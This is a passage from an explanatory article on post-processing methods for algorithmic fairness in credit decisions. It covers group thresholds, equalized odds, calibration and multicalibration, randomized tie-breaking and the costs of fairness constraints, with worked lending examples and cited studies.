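Losses are scaled so that no single mistake counts for more than 1. At any threshold, the share of people above it on the model's scores may differ from the share above it on the ideal scores. The quantity d is the largest such difference across all thresholds, measured separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. If d is 0.01, the adjusted rule's average loss per person is at most about 0.028 higher than that of the best possible rule. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

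But nobody observes the ideal scores, so a lender can't calculate d. The theorem also assumes the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes is known, whereas a real lender estimates it from limited, incomplete records. And when a developer can use only a restricted type of model, the scores may be far from ideal. Blake Woodworth and colleagues (2017) constructed cases of this kind in which adjusting a finished model does worse than building the constraint into training. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found no sign of such cases in experiments on survey data, where standard methods probably produce nearly ideal scores.

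If the features predict repayment badly for one group, even the best equalized odds rule may be poor for everyone, and so may a rule that comes close to it. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend the adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

### The credit-score case study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, so one default loses about as much as 4.6 good loans earn. The lender can change how many loans it makes as well as who receives them.

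| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum profit | The most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per race, with equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per race, with random decisions in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per race, with equal selection rates | 69.8% |

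Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under the race-blind rule. Demographic parity reversed this difference. Equal opportunity removed it and cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity did because it limited the lender to points below all four curves. The scores were most accurate for white people, and equalized odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy. The ranking of the rules does not always hold. In the 1,300-loan example, equalized odds and demographic parity cost the same.

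The case study also supports an argument about incentives. With a single threshold, a lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, even though poor predictions lead it to refuse creditworthy people in that group. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria shift this "burden of uncertainty" to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data. The incentive is especially strong under equalized odds, because poor predictions for even a small group limit how accurately the lender can classify everyone else.

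This seems right about the direction of the incentive but too optimistic about who bears the burden. In the case study, equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so creditworthy people of every race found loans slightly harder to get. In the 1,300-loan example, equalized odds reduces the number of creditworthy people approved in A from 550 to 481 and raises the number in B from 310 to 334. Applicants bear much of the burden until better data arrive, or indefinitely if no better data exist.

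### Allowing a small gap

Exact equality is often more than anyone needs. Cruz and Hardt turn the search for a rule with a limited gap into a linear programme, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Write T and F for a group's true and false positive rates, r for the largest gap allowed, g for what a repaid loan earns and c for what a default costs. For the example lender, the problem is to minimize

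c × (410 × F_A + 590 × F_B) + g × (590 × (1 − T_A) + 410 × (1 − T_B))

subject to three conditions:

- |T_A − T_B| ≤ r
- |F_A − F_B| ≤ r
- each group's point (F, T) lies on or below that group's curve, and on or above the diagonal.

The first part of the sum is the cost of lending to people who default, and the second is the income lost by refusing people who would repay. Setting r to zero gives exact equalized odds. Keeping the number of loans at 1,300 adds one more linear condition. The solutions are then:

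| Largest gap allowed | Loans in A | Loans in B | Loans repaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 680 | 620 | 815 |
| 2 points | 683 | 617 | 825 |
| 5 points | 706 | 594 | 832 |

The first 2 points of tolerance recover 10 repayments while moving only 3 loans between the groups. Nearly all the gain comes from better decisions within A, because the lender no longer has to approve people who score 0.2 while refusing people who score 0.5. Cruz and Hardt give a similar example, in which a tolerance of 5 points removes the need for random decisions.

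The mathematics doesn't determine how large r should be. Someone who thinks creditworthy people in both groups have an equal claim to a loan should want a reason for each point of tolerance. Avoiding decisions that help nobody is a fairly good reason for the first 2 points here. The next 3 points are harder to justify this way, since they mostly move loans from B back to A.

### More than two options, or no group label

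Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. A lender might refuse an applicant, offer a small loan or offer a large one. Demographic parity then requires each option to go to the same share of every group, and a single threshold on a single score can no longer describe the decision rule.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, handle this with one linear programme that covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. (It can't cover predictive parity, which compares people after sorting them by the decision.) Their rule gives a person with features x the option y that has the lowest value of

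cost(x, y) + Σ_k P(k | x) × w(y, k)

Here cost(x, y) is the expected cost of giving this person option y, P(k | x) is the probability that the person belongs to group k, and w(y, k) is a positive or negative adjustment that the linear programme sets for that group and option. When there are two options, the constraint is demographic parity and each person's group is known, the rule reduces to a separate threshold for each group.

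The same formula works when the lender doesn't know an applicant's group. For demographic parity with two options, the applicant's threshold is the average of the group thresholds, weighted by the applicant's chance of belonging to each group. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, and the lender estimates from an applicant's surname and address that they have a 75% chance of belonging to B. Their threshold is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.275. Equalized odds is harder to apply because the lender has to predict group and outcome jointly.

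Setting thresholds by predicted group membership can equalize the groups' averages, but it distributes the help unevenly within each group. A member of B with a surname and address typical of A faces nearly A's threshold, while a member of A with a surname and address typical of B gets most of the reduction meant for B. The guarantee of equal averages also depends on the group predictions being multicalibrated, meaning that their probabilities are right on average within many overlapping subsets of people, not only overall. Predictions based on surnames and addresses may well fail this test because their errors tend to cluster by neighbourhood.

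Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) build on the same idea in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, but allow other requirements alongside fairness. A bank could cap the share of cases in which the model declines to decide, or the share of decisions that differ from those of its previous model. They also prove limits on how far the resulting rule can miss its targets when the bank has only a finite sample.

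Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, drop earlier methods' assumption that scores are continuous and ties essentially never happen. Their rule gives every option some probability of being chosen, with much higher probabilities for options whose adjusted scores are better. A setting controls how concentrated the probabilities are, and at low values the rule is almost deterministic. A developer who wants no randomness can always take the most probable option, but may then slightly exceed the permitted gap.

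*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) proposes a much simpler method for models that take the group as an input. It runs the model twice for each person, once with each group label, and averages the two scores, so nobody needs to know the person's real group. On three standard datasets, this reduced the gap in selection rates by up to 38% and changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. The paper also proves that averaging achieves exact demographic parity under certain assumptions. Those assumptions have to be strong, because averaging removes the direct effect of the label but not the effects of its proxies. Selection rates will usually still differ unless the other features have similar distributions in both groups.

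### Is it fair to decide by lot?

Under equal opportunity, the example lender has 168 loans for the 300 people in A who score 0.5, and nothing it knows distinguishes them. A lottery is an easy way of choosing to defend. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their defence on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. According to Broome, people can have claims to a good, based for instance on need or merit, and a claim doesn't disappear when someone else receives the good. When there isn't enough for everyone with an equal claim, giving each of them an equal chance comes closest to satisfying all the claims.

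Jain and colleagues also argue that if many lenders use the same model and break ties in the same way, they will all refuse the same people. In their simulations, each decision-maker gave half of its places to the strongest candidates and drew lots for the rest among people near the cutoff. This lowered the expected quality of the selected candidates by about 2% and, with more than two decision-makers, reduced the share of people refused by every decision-maker by over 20%.

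Group thresholds may also violate Broome's principle. Under equal opportunity, a person who scores 0.5 has a 56% chance of a loan in group A and a 100% chance in group B. This is unfair if equal scores mean equal claims, which is also the point in dispute over individual fairness.

Equalized odds raises a further problem, because the lender also draws lots between people in A whom it *can* tell apart. Broome thought weaker claims deserve a smaller chance, but still some, since it would be odd for a claim to count for nothing because it fell slightly short. Brad Hooker objected that if one person will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger, a lottery for it would be very unfair if the second person won. Jain and colleagues accept the point for very unequal claims, so they keep their lotteries close to the cutoff.

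*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and questions whether unequal claims call for a lottery at all. Broome gives no argument for the view that they do beyond its plausibility, and fairness may just require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, a badly designed lottery can be worse than none. If two people's claims entitle them to chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving them chances of 1 and 0 is closer to this ideal than giving each 0.5.

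The rule with two thresholds and a fixed probability between them has this defect. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol et al., 2024) examined it on the same credit data, with scores from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Black applicants in the random range had a 97.2% chance, a probability the rule gave to no white applicant.

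Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a smooth curve that rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. The applicant with 49.5 then has between 2.6 and 5.25 times the chance of the applicant with 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points and the error rates stayed almost equal, so there seems to be no good reason to use the fixed probability.

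A similar problem arises in research funding, where several agencies now fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of funding by more than 30 percentage points. They recommend making that chance rise in a straight line with the score, between a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A steeper line selects better proposals but makes each reviewer's opinion matter more.

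Smoothing can't remove every objection to equalized odds. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that a funder should never support a proposal while rejecting a clearly stronger one. The example lender breaks this principle when it approves 30 people in A who score 0.2 and refuses 150 who score 0.5. It could instead approve 470 of the 500 who score 0.8, 210 of the 300 who score 0.5 and nobody who scores 0.2, with the same 680 loans and 481 repayments. But it would then refuse 30 people who score 0.8 while approving others who score 0.5. A rule that never passed over a stronger applicant in A for a weaker one would lie on A's curve, but equalized odds requires a point below it.

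Funding agencies draw lots because they can't reliably rank the proposals near the cutoff. The lender can rank these applicants but ignores the ranking to make group A's error rates match group B's. Ignoring the ranking is much harder to justify to the applicants passed over, particularly since nobody in group B benefits.

Lotteries are harder still to defend in criminal justice. Jain and colleagues exclude this setting from their argument because defendants don't compete for a limited supply of freedom, and a court should judge each case separately. Small and colleagues nevertheless tested their smooth lottery on COMPAS scores. Smoothing the lottery would not address a defendant's objection to being detained because of a random draw. Similar reasoning applies, with less at stake, to a lender with enough money to approve everyone who meets its standard.

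Xian and Zhao note that people with identical features may find it unfair when random decisions treat them differently, and suggest accepting approximate equality to avoid randomization. If the example lender allowed a gap of 2 points, it could stop holding lotteries between people in A with different scores. It would still draw lots among people with the same score, unless it found new information to distinguish them.

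## Adjusting the scores themselves

Moving thresholds is enough when a lender makes a single yes-or-no decision. But many lenders also use scores to set interest rates or credit limits, or sell the scores to firms that choose their own thresholds. The scores themselves then have to meet the criterion, and methods built for decisions may not achieve this. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which methods designed for yes-or-no outputs did worse on scores than methods designed for scores.

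### Testing calibration

To test calibration within groups, the lender sorts each group's past borrowers into score bands and compares the average score in each band with the share who repaid. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) uses ten bands of width 0.1. The average gap, weighted by the number of people in each band, is the expected calibration error.

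Suppose the example lender's scores are accurate, except that B's 300 applicants who scored 0.5 repay at a rate of 0.6.

| Score | Repay in A | Repay in B | Repay in both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 40 of 200 = 20% | 100 of 500 = 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 150 of 300 = 50% | 180 of 300 = 60% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% | 80% |

The calibration error is zero in A and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 in B, but only 0.015 for both groups together. If A's 300 had repaid at 0.4, the two errors would have cancelled and the last column would have looked perfectly calibrated, so the lender has to test each group separately.

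A 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance with 300 borrowers in the band, but it could easily be with 30. A real lender would also have no repayment records for the first row.

On small datasets the result can also depend on the bands. Hansen and colleagues tried to correct a decision tree trained on a medical survey of about 10,000 people. When they measured error in bands, the correction reduced the worst group's error from 0.261 to 0.156. On a smoothed measure without bands, the error went from 0.166 to 0.155, a difference within the noise.

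### Repairing it

The obvious repair is to change B's scores of 0.5 to 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, this changes no decisions. But a lender with a threshold of 0.55 would now approve 300 profitable applicants in B whom it would otherwise have refused. If the lender bases interest rates on scores, the repair also stops it from charging these people for risk they don't pose.

Real scores take many values, so developers usually fit a curve that converts old scores into new ones. To repair calibration within groups, they fit a separate curve for each group, preferably on records that the model wasn't trained on. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls, so it never reverses the order of two people in the same group. In this example, it would change B's scores to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Platt scaling couldn't raise the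 middle score that far without moving the other two.

A badly fitting curve can make calibration much worse. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) includes a model of laptop ownership in American census data. Isotonic regression lowered the model's calibration error across many groups from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling raised it to 0.41. A jump that large looks like a failed fit, and repeating the band test after adjusting the scores should catch it.

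### Calibration for many groups at once

Refitting B's scores makes them correct for B on average. Suppose half of B's 300 applicants in the middle band are women, who repay at 0.7, and half are men, who repay at 0.5. The new score of 0.6 is too low for the women and too high for the men, whose old score was correct.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore propose multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated, within a tolerance, in every group on a long list of overlapping groups. The list might contain every large enough group that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as people who share four particular attributes, whether or not the law protects the group. They don't require calibration in every possible group, which no imperfect model can achieve, because the lender can be blamed only for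 patterns it could have found beforehand.

Their algorithm is a loop:

1. Find a group on the list and a score band where the average score differs from the actual rate by more than the tolerance.
2. Shift the scores of everyone in that group and band by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group and band remain.

Suppose the list contains four groups: A, B, men and women. Suppose also that among A's applicants with a score of 0.5, half of the men and half of the women repay. Starting from the original scores, the loop makes three corrections.

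| Correction | Score of the 150 women in B | Score of the 150 men in B | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Add 0.1 for B in the 0.5 band | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Add 0.1 for women in the 0.6 band | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Subtract 0.1 for men in the 0.6 band | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

The women in B end up with the right score even though "women in B" was never on the list. (This is lucky. In general, the developer has to list a combination to be sure of protecting it.)

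The last column explains why the loop stops. It adds up the squared differences between people's scores, x, and their true chances of repaying, p. If the loop shifts m people by their average error δ, the total falls by

Σ(p − x)² − Σ(p − x − δ)² = 2δ × Σ(p − x) − m × δ² = m × δ²

because Σ(p − x) = m × δ. The total can't go below zero, so the loop can't run forever. If it corrects only errors of at least 0.05 among at least 100 people, each correction removes at least 0.25, and a total of 6 allows at most 24 corrections.

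A real lender has to estimate the errors from a sample, and checking the same records repeatedly risks fitting the noise in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with techniques from data privacy research. To score new applicants, the developer saves the corrections and applies them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

Unlike a constraint on error rates, multicalibration should barely reduce accuracy, because every correction brings the scores closer to the truth. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a version of this. They also think accuracy within each group is the right goal in some cases, such as genetic testing for Tay-Sachs disease. The disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and lowering their risk estimates to equalize error rates would only mislead them.

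### When multicalibration beats ordinary training

Ordinary training also reduces prediction error, so it may achieve most of the desired calibration without a separate correction. Hansen and colleagues tested this by running multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tables of personal data and recording the worst calibration error among 10 to 20 overlapping groups. For simple neural networks, logistic regression and random forests, the algorithms usually made little difference, except on mortgage data, where they reduced this error by 0.03 to 0.07. In one of the mortgage tests, though, setting records aside for the correction lowered accuracy by about 2%.

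The algorithms helped more with types of model that tend to produce badly calibrated scores. But isotonic regression, fitted to everyone at once, often did about as well with far less computation. Larger image and text models also benefited. In one test on medical images, the worst group's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains on tabular data. The method adds the model's own score to the features, trains decision trees to correct the remaining errors, and repeats this until the error on held-out records stops falling. The developer names the features to protect but doesn't have to list groups. Across 11 datasets and a very large set of groups, the method reduced calibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm.

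This probably contradicts Hansen and colleagues less than Tax and colleagues say. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the error that chance alone would produce, so the same slight miscalibration counts for more in a bigger dataset. The improvement was 93% in a dataset of 3.2 million people, but only 4% among 30,000 credit card customers and 3% in a medical survey of 11,000 people. A lender with a few tens of thousands of records should probably expect little improvement. The results in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) fall somewhere between those of the other two papers. Some of its trained models already had low errors, but a correction generally reduced them further.

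MCGrad, developed mostly by people at Meta, beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live use there. The published results cover accuracy and overall calibration but not calibration across demographic groups, so they are stronger evidence of the method's usefulness than of its fairness.

All these methods need reliable outcome data to correct the scores against. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) addresses cases where the outcome labels are only indirect or noisy. In its simulations, estimates of calibration error became twice as accurate with four times as much data, which is the usual statistical rate.

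### Calibration with one equal error rate

The original lender's scores are all accurate, but the average score among people who would repay is 0.68 in A and only 0.54 in B. The lender might want to close that gap while keeping its scores calibrated.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, prove that it can equalize at most one error of this kind. They define the errors on the scores themselves. The false negative error is the average of 1 − score among people who would repay, and the false positive error is the average score among people who would default. In a group with base rate p, calibration ties the two together:

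false negative error = (1 − p)/p × false positive error

The lender's errors are 0.317 and 0.456 in A, and 0.456 and 0.317 in B. One is 0.69 times the other in A and 1.44 times in B. Short of perfect prediction, the lender can therefore equalize one of the errors, or one weighted sum of them, but nothing more. (This concerns average scores. It doesn't rule out Reich and Vijaykumar's method, which equalizes the error rates of *decisions*.)

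Pleiss and colleagues assume that the lender already has the best scores it can get, so the only way to match the errors is to make the better-served group's scores worse. Their method picks a random share w of that group and replaces each person's score with the group's base rate:

w = (target error − current error) / (error if everyone got the base rate − current error)

The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group repays at the base rate. To match B's false negative error, the lender would have to raise A's from 0.317 to 0.456. But even giving everyone in A the group's base rate of 0.59 as a score would raise the error to only 0.41, so no less accurate calibrated score for A can match B's error. Pleiss and colleagues encountered the same problem when they tried to equalize false positive errors between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data.

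If better records reduced B's false negative error to 0.36, w would be 0.043/0.093, or about 46%. Nearly half of A's applicants would get a score of 0.59 regardless of what the lender knew about them. The lender would approve all of them at a threshold of 0.5, including people it had scored at 0.2, and refuse all of them at a threshold of 0.6, including people it had scored at 0.8. The gap in false positive errors would also widen, from 21 points to 27.

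This is levelling down, since withholding information about A does nothing for B. Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method for this reason, and because randomly ignoring a person's record is hard to accept in a consequential decision. They also prove that no other calibrated method can satisfy the condition with fewer errors. In their tests, the method added few errors only for a heart disease model whose weighted errors were already nearly equal. They suggest choosing between calibration and equal error rates in most cases, or improving the predictions for the group with the larger errors. Improving the predictions seems clearly better when it is possible.

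### Giving both groups the same distribution of scores

A lender that sells its scores may want demographic parity at every threshold a buyer could choose. This requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups. The standard method keeps each person's rank within their group and replaces their score with the average of the two groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size.

| Rank within the group | Old score in A | Old score in B | New score |
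| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 200 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Next 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Next 300 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Last 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Any threshold now selects equal shares of A and B. The lender has to choose at random which 200 people in A keep a score of 0.8 and which 300 drop to 0.65, since nothing distinguishes them.

The scores are no longer calibrated within groups. People with a new score of 0.65 repay at a rate of 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Their combined rate is 0.65, so a buyer who tested calibration without group labels would find nothing wrong.

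*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching whole distributions is often excessive, because it changes scores in ranges nobody is concerned about. Pay-transparency rules, for example, concern medians and quartiles, and lending audits concern approval rates. The paper's method takes a list of score levels and requires a given share of every group to fall at or below each one. It then changes the scores as little as possible, as measured by squared error. It needs each person's group, but the developer can set the adjustments using records without outcomes. If many people share a score, the method adds a little random noise to separate them.

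Suppose the lender requires half of each group to score below 0.5. B already meets this condition. In A, the lender only has to lower the 300 scores of 0.5 to 0.49. The squared changes sum to 0.03, compared with 27 for matching the whole distributions.

That comparison understates how much the local version affects applicants. At a threshold of 0.5, both methods approve exactly the same people, and the 300 applicants in A lose their loans either way. The local version's advantage is for anyone who uses the scores for something else, such as setting interest rates, but it achieves parity only at the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the lender would still select 50% of A and 20% of B.

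### Good applicants behind a calibrated score

A lender that gave everyone in B a score of 0.41 would be calibrated while refusing them all. Ignoring a single feature can have a similar but milder effect. Suppose employment history alone separates B's applicants who score 0.5 from those who score 0.2, and the lender stops using it for B. The lender can no longer tell these 800 people apart. Since 250 of them would repay, it gives them all a score of 0.31.

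The scores are still calibrated, but the lender now refuses everyone in B except the 200 people who score 0.8. Its true positive rate in B falls from 75.6% to 39%, and it turns away 250 creditworthy people instead of 100. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender loses nothing, because loans to people with a 50% chance of repaying only break even. The lender could do this on purpose, or simply not build a better model for B. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worry about the second case, where an algorithm concentrates on more profitable groups and gives everyone else a low fixed score.

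Multicalibration would expose the omission if employment history were on file. People in B with a good employment history would score 0.31 but repay at a rate of 0.5, and the loop would correct their scores. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states more generally that calibration alone doesn't guarantee good predictions, while multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups does. But if the lender never collected employment histories in B, no group on the list can be defined by them.

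Gaps in information do the most harm when places are scarce. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, show that nearly all the places can go to the group the predictor knows more about. For example, suppose a programme has 100 places and draws from two schools of 1,000 pupils, each with 100 pupils who would succeed. In the first school, good records identify 100 pupils with a 55% chance of success and leave the rest at 5%. The second school has no useful records, so every pupil gets a score of 10%. The scores are calibrated in both schools, but choosing the pupils with the highest scores gives every place to the first school.

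Equal opportunity overcorrects here. To equalize the true positive rates, the programme would have to give about 85 places to pupils from the second school, chosen more or less at random, and the expected number of successes would fall from 55 to 17. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose counting only the successes each group could achieve if it received all the places, which is 55 for the first school and 10 for the second. Equalizing the share of these achievable successes that each school attains splits the places evenly and gives about 32 successes. This is a reasonable compromise, but 45 of the second school's 50 places would still go to pupils who don't succeed, and only better records would change that.

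Better records wouldn't help if the facts they contain result from injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit their claims to discrimination that arises while a model learns from data. If employers have underpaid people in B for years, multicalibrated scores will accurately reflect the low salaries.

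## Judging what an adjustment achieves and who pays for it

A lender that has changed its thresholds or scores can easily check whether the gap between groups has closed. It is harder to tell whether another method would have closed the gap with smaller losses, and whether the right people are bearing the losses. Large experiments and one theorem now answer the question about methods fairly well, but the dispute over who should bear the losses is mostly moral.

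### Comparing methods on equal terms

Post-processing is the simplest way to impose a constraint, and hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt tested such claims by training 11,000 models on six datasets of tabular data. Five come from a large American census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and commuting time, and the sixth covers health care use. Cruz and Hardt paired four standard types of model with five fairness methods, some of which change the training data and others the training process. Including the standard models without a fairness method, this gave 20 methods, and they trained each 50 times per dataset with different settings.

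Comparing the results fairly is difficult because the methods start from different models and leave gaps of different sizes. Suppose model X is right 80% of the time and has a 20-point gap in error rates, while model Y is right 78% of the time and has a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both counts. Cruz and Hardt get round this with "unprocessing", which is roughly post-processing in reverse:

1. Take Y's scores and choose the group thresholds that make its decisions as accurate as possible, ignoring the gap. Suppose its accuracy rises to 79%.
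2. Compare this with X's best accuracy of 80%. X has the better scores.
3. Adjust X's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points, then compare its accuracy with Y's original 78%.

The experiment had 11 versions, some with four racial groups and some with two. In every version, the most accurate model, once its thresholds were adjusted, matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

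Fairness-aware training still had some use. In three of the five main census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt infer that the method helped by finding better scores to which the threshold adjustment could be applied. Extra computation may partly explain this, since training with one of the methods took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

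The result may not carry over to images or text, which the experiments left out. Threshold adjustment relies on nearly ideal scores, which standard methods may not produce from such data. Images and text contain so much information that it is hard to know how much of it a model has missed. Training with a constraint could change what the model learns from that information, but moving a threshold can't. The experiments also covered only equalized odds, and they judged performance by accuracy, which treats making a bad loan and turning down a good one as equally serious.

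### One tool in eight evaluations

Narla studied what happens when someone applies an off-the-shelf tool to ordinary models. The tool, ThresholdOptimizer, is part of the open-source package Fairlearn and sets group thresholds automatically. Narla used it on 21 models in eight evaluations, which included criminal justice, law school, health care, school grades and two kinds of lending. These are the results for demographic parity:

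| Gap in selection rates before | Models | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Under 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The five failures in the first row seem to be problems of measurement and set-up. In four of them, groups of fewer than 30 people determined the size of the gap. Without those groups, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure involved a random forest that predicted students' maths results, and the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. Random forests almost memorize their training records, and the tool had set its thresholds on those same records. When Narla set the thresholds on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Cruz and Hardt always used separate records, and much larger datasets, which probably explains why they saw no such failures.

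Narla concludes that a constraint can do harm when the original gap is small, and recommends measuring the gap before applying the tool. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the harm is thin. Three small gaps widened, one of them only from 1.8 points to 1.9. The other two came from a single dataset of agricultural loans, in which the groups were types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. There the tool raised the share of borrowers flagged as likely to default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, which made a much larger gap possible.

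The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Lending Club data, where the adjusted model flagged about 40% of every income group. A change of objective explains at least part of this. The original models flagged anyone who was more likely than not to default. Narla set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: defaulters correctly flagged and repayers correctly left alone. If π is the overall default rate, flagging someone with default probability p improves this average when

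p/π > (1 − p)/(1 − π), or equivalently when p > π

About 20% of these borrowers defaulted. If the scores were accurate, the new objective alone would therefore move the cut-off from a 50% risk of default to a 20% risk. Narla did not run the tool without a fairness constraint, so the study can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the objective. This also applies to the reported losses of accuracy, which reached 16 percentage points.

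Two of the eight evaluations also use the same law school records, which supply five of the 14 large gaps. If those records are counted only once, the tool narrowed 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large gaps, depending on which version is kept. Excluding small groups as well raises this to 10 of 11 or 11 of 12. These results still support the main finding that group thresholds usually narrow a large gap if the groups are big enough to measure and the developer sets the thresholds on fresh records.

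### The best trade-off any method can reach

A proof can rule out better methods that nobody has tried yet, which experiments can't do. Wilms and Heitz's theorem on separate group thresholds rules them out for one fairness measure at a time.

The proof works by swapping people within a group while keeping the group's selection rate fixed. If a rule approves someone with a low chance of repaying and refuses someone in the same group with a higher chance, swapping the two earns the lender more without changing the selection rate. Only a rule that approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above some cut-off can't be improved this way. The argument applies to each group separately because the fairness measure depends only on each group's average. It also applies whether the developer changed the data, the training or the outputs. In the lender example, therefore, no system with the same information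 could make 1,300 loans at equal selection rates and have more than 815 repaid.

(The theorem doesn't cover equalized odds, which has to equalize two rates at once. This is why the best rule for equalized odds can need lotteries.)

The result becomes stranger if the fairness measure counts how a decision affects the person. Suppose, as before, that an applicant gains 1 by repaying a loan and loses 1 by defaulting. The lender also earns 1 from a repaid loan, but loses only 0.5 from a default, perhaps because it can recover some of the money.

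| Score | Lender's average gain from a loan | Applicant's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the average gain is 0.30 in A and 0.12 in B. No rule can raise B's average, so to equalize the two, the lender has to reduce the total gain in A by 180. Refusing someone who scores 0.8 reduces it by 0.6 and costs the lender 0.7. Approving someone who scores 0.2 also reduces it by 0.6 but costs the lender only 0.2. The cheapest rule that equalizes the averages therefore approves all 200 people in A who score 0.2, 160 of whom will default, and all 300 who score 0.5, but refuses 100 of the 500 who score 0.8.

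Wilms and Heitz used the same gains and losses in a simulated population. Once they required a gap below 0.18, the best rule in one of the two groups favoured people who were *less* likely to succeed. They note that such values are realistic for a medical treatment that saves sick patients and seriously harms healthy ones. Demographic parity and equal opportunity never produce this reversal. It appears when a rule has to equalize benefits and harming the group that is ahead does so with the smallest loss. Maximin, with the same values, would not change the lender's original rule.

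### The price when places are limited

Maximin can greatly reduce the number of successes in other settings, as Bachmat and Livni Navon show for programmes with a fixed number of places. They divide the number of successes without a fairness rule by the number with it. In the earlier example of two schools competing for 100 places, this ratio is 3.2 for equal opportunity, since expected successes fall from 55 to 17. It is 1.7 for the version that counts only achievable successes.

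The price of equal opportunity and of maximin provably has no upper limit. Suppose each pupil in the second school, which has no useful records, had a 1% chance of success instead of 10%. Maximin would give that school 98 of the 100 places, because only that split would give each school about one success. The total would fall from 55 to about 2, a price of 28.

Proportional fairness, an idea from research on dividing resources, avoids this extreme. With two groups of equal size, it selects the allocation that maximizes the product of the groups' successes. In the 1% case, it would split the places evenly and produce 28 successes. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, if the scores are calibrated and the two groups are of equal size, this rule always achieves at least half of the possible successes. The guarantee weakens if the sizes differ, and would fall to a tenth if the school with good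 records had only a tenth of the pupils. The guarantee for achievable equal opportunity also shrinks as the number of groups grows, to one fifth with five groups.

These figures give a place no value unless the pupil succeeds. That seems too low for a school programme, since a pupil who falls short may still learn a good deal, though it may be about right for a scarce specialist appointment, which does little for someone who isn't ill.

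### When equality makes people worse off

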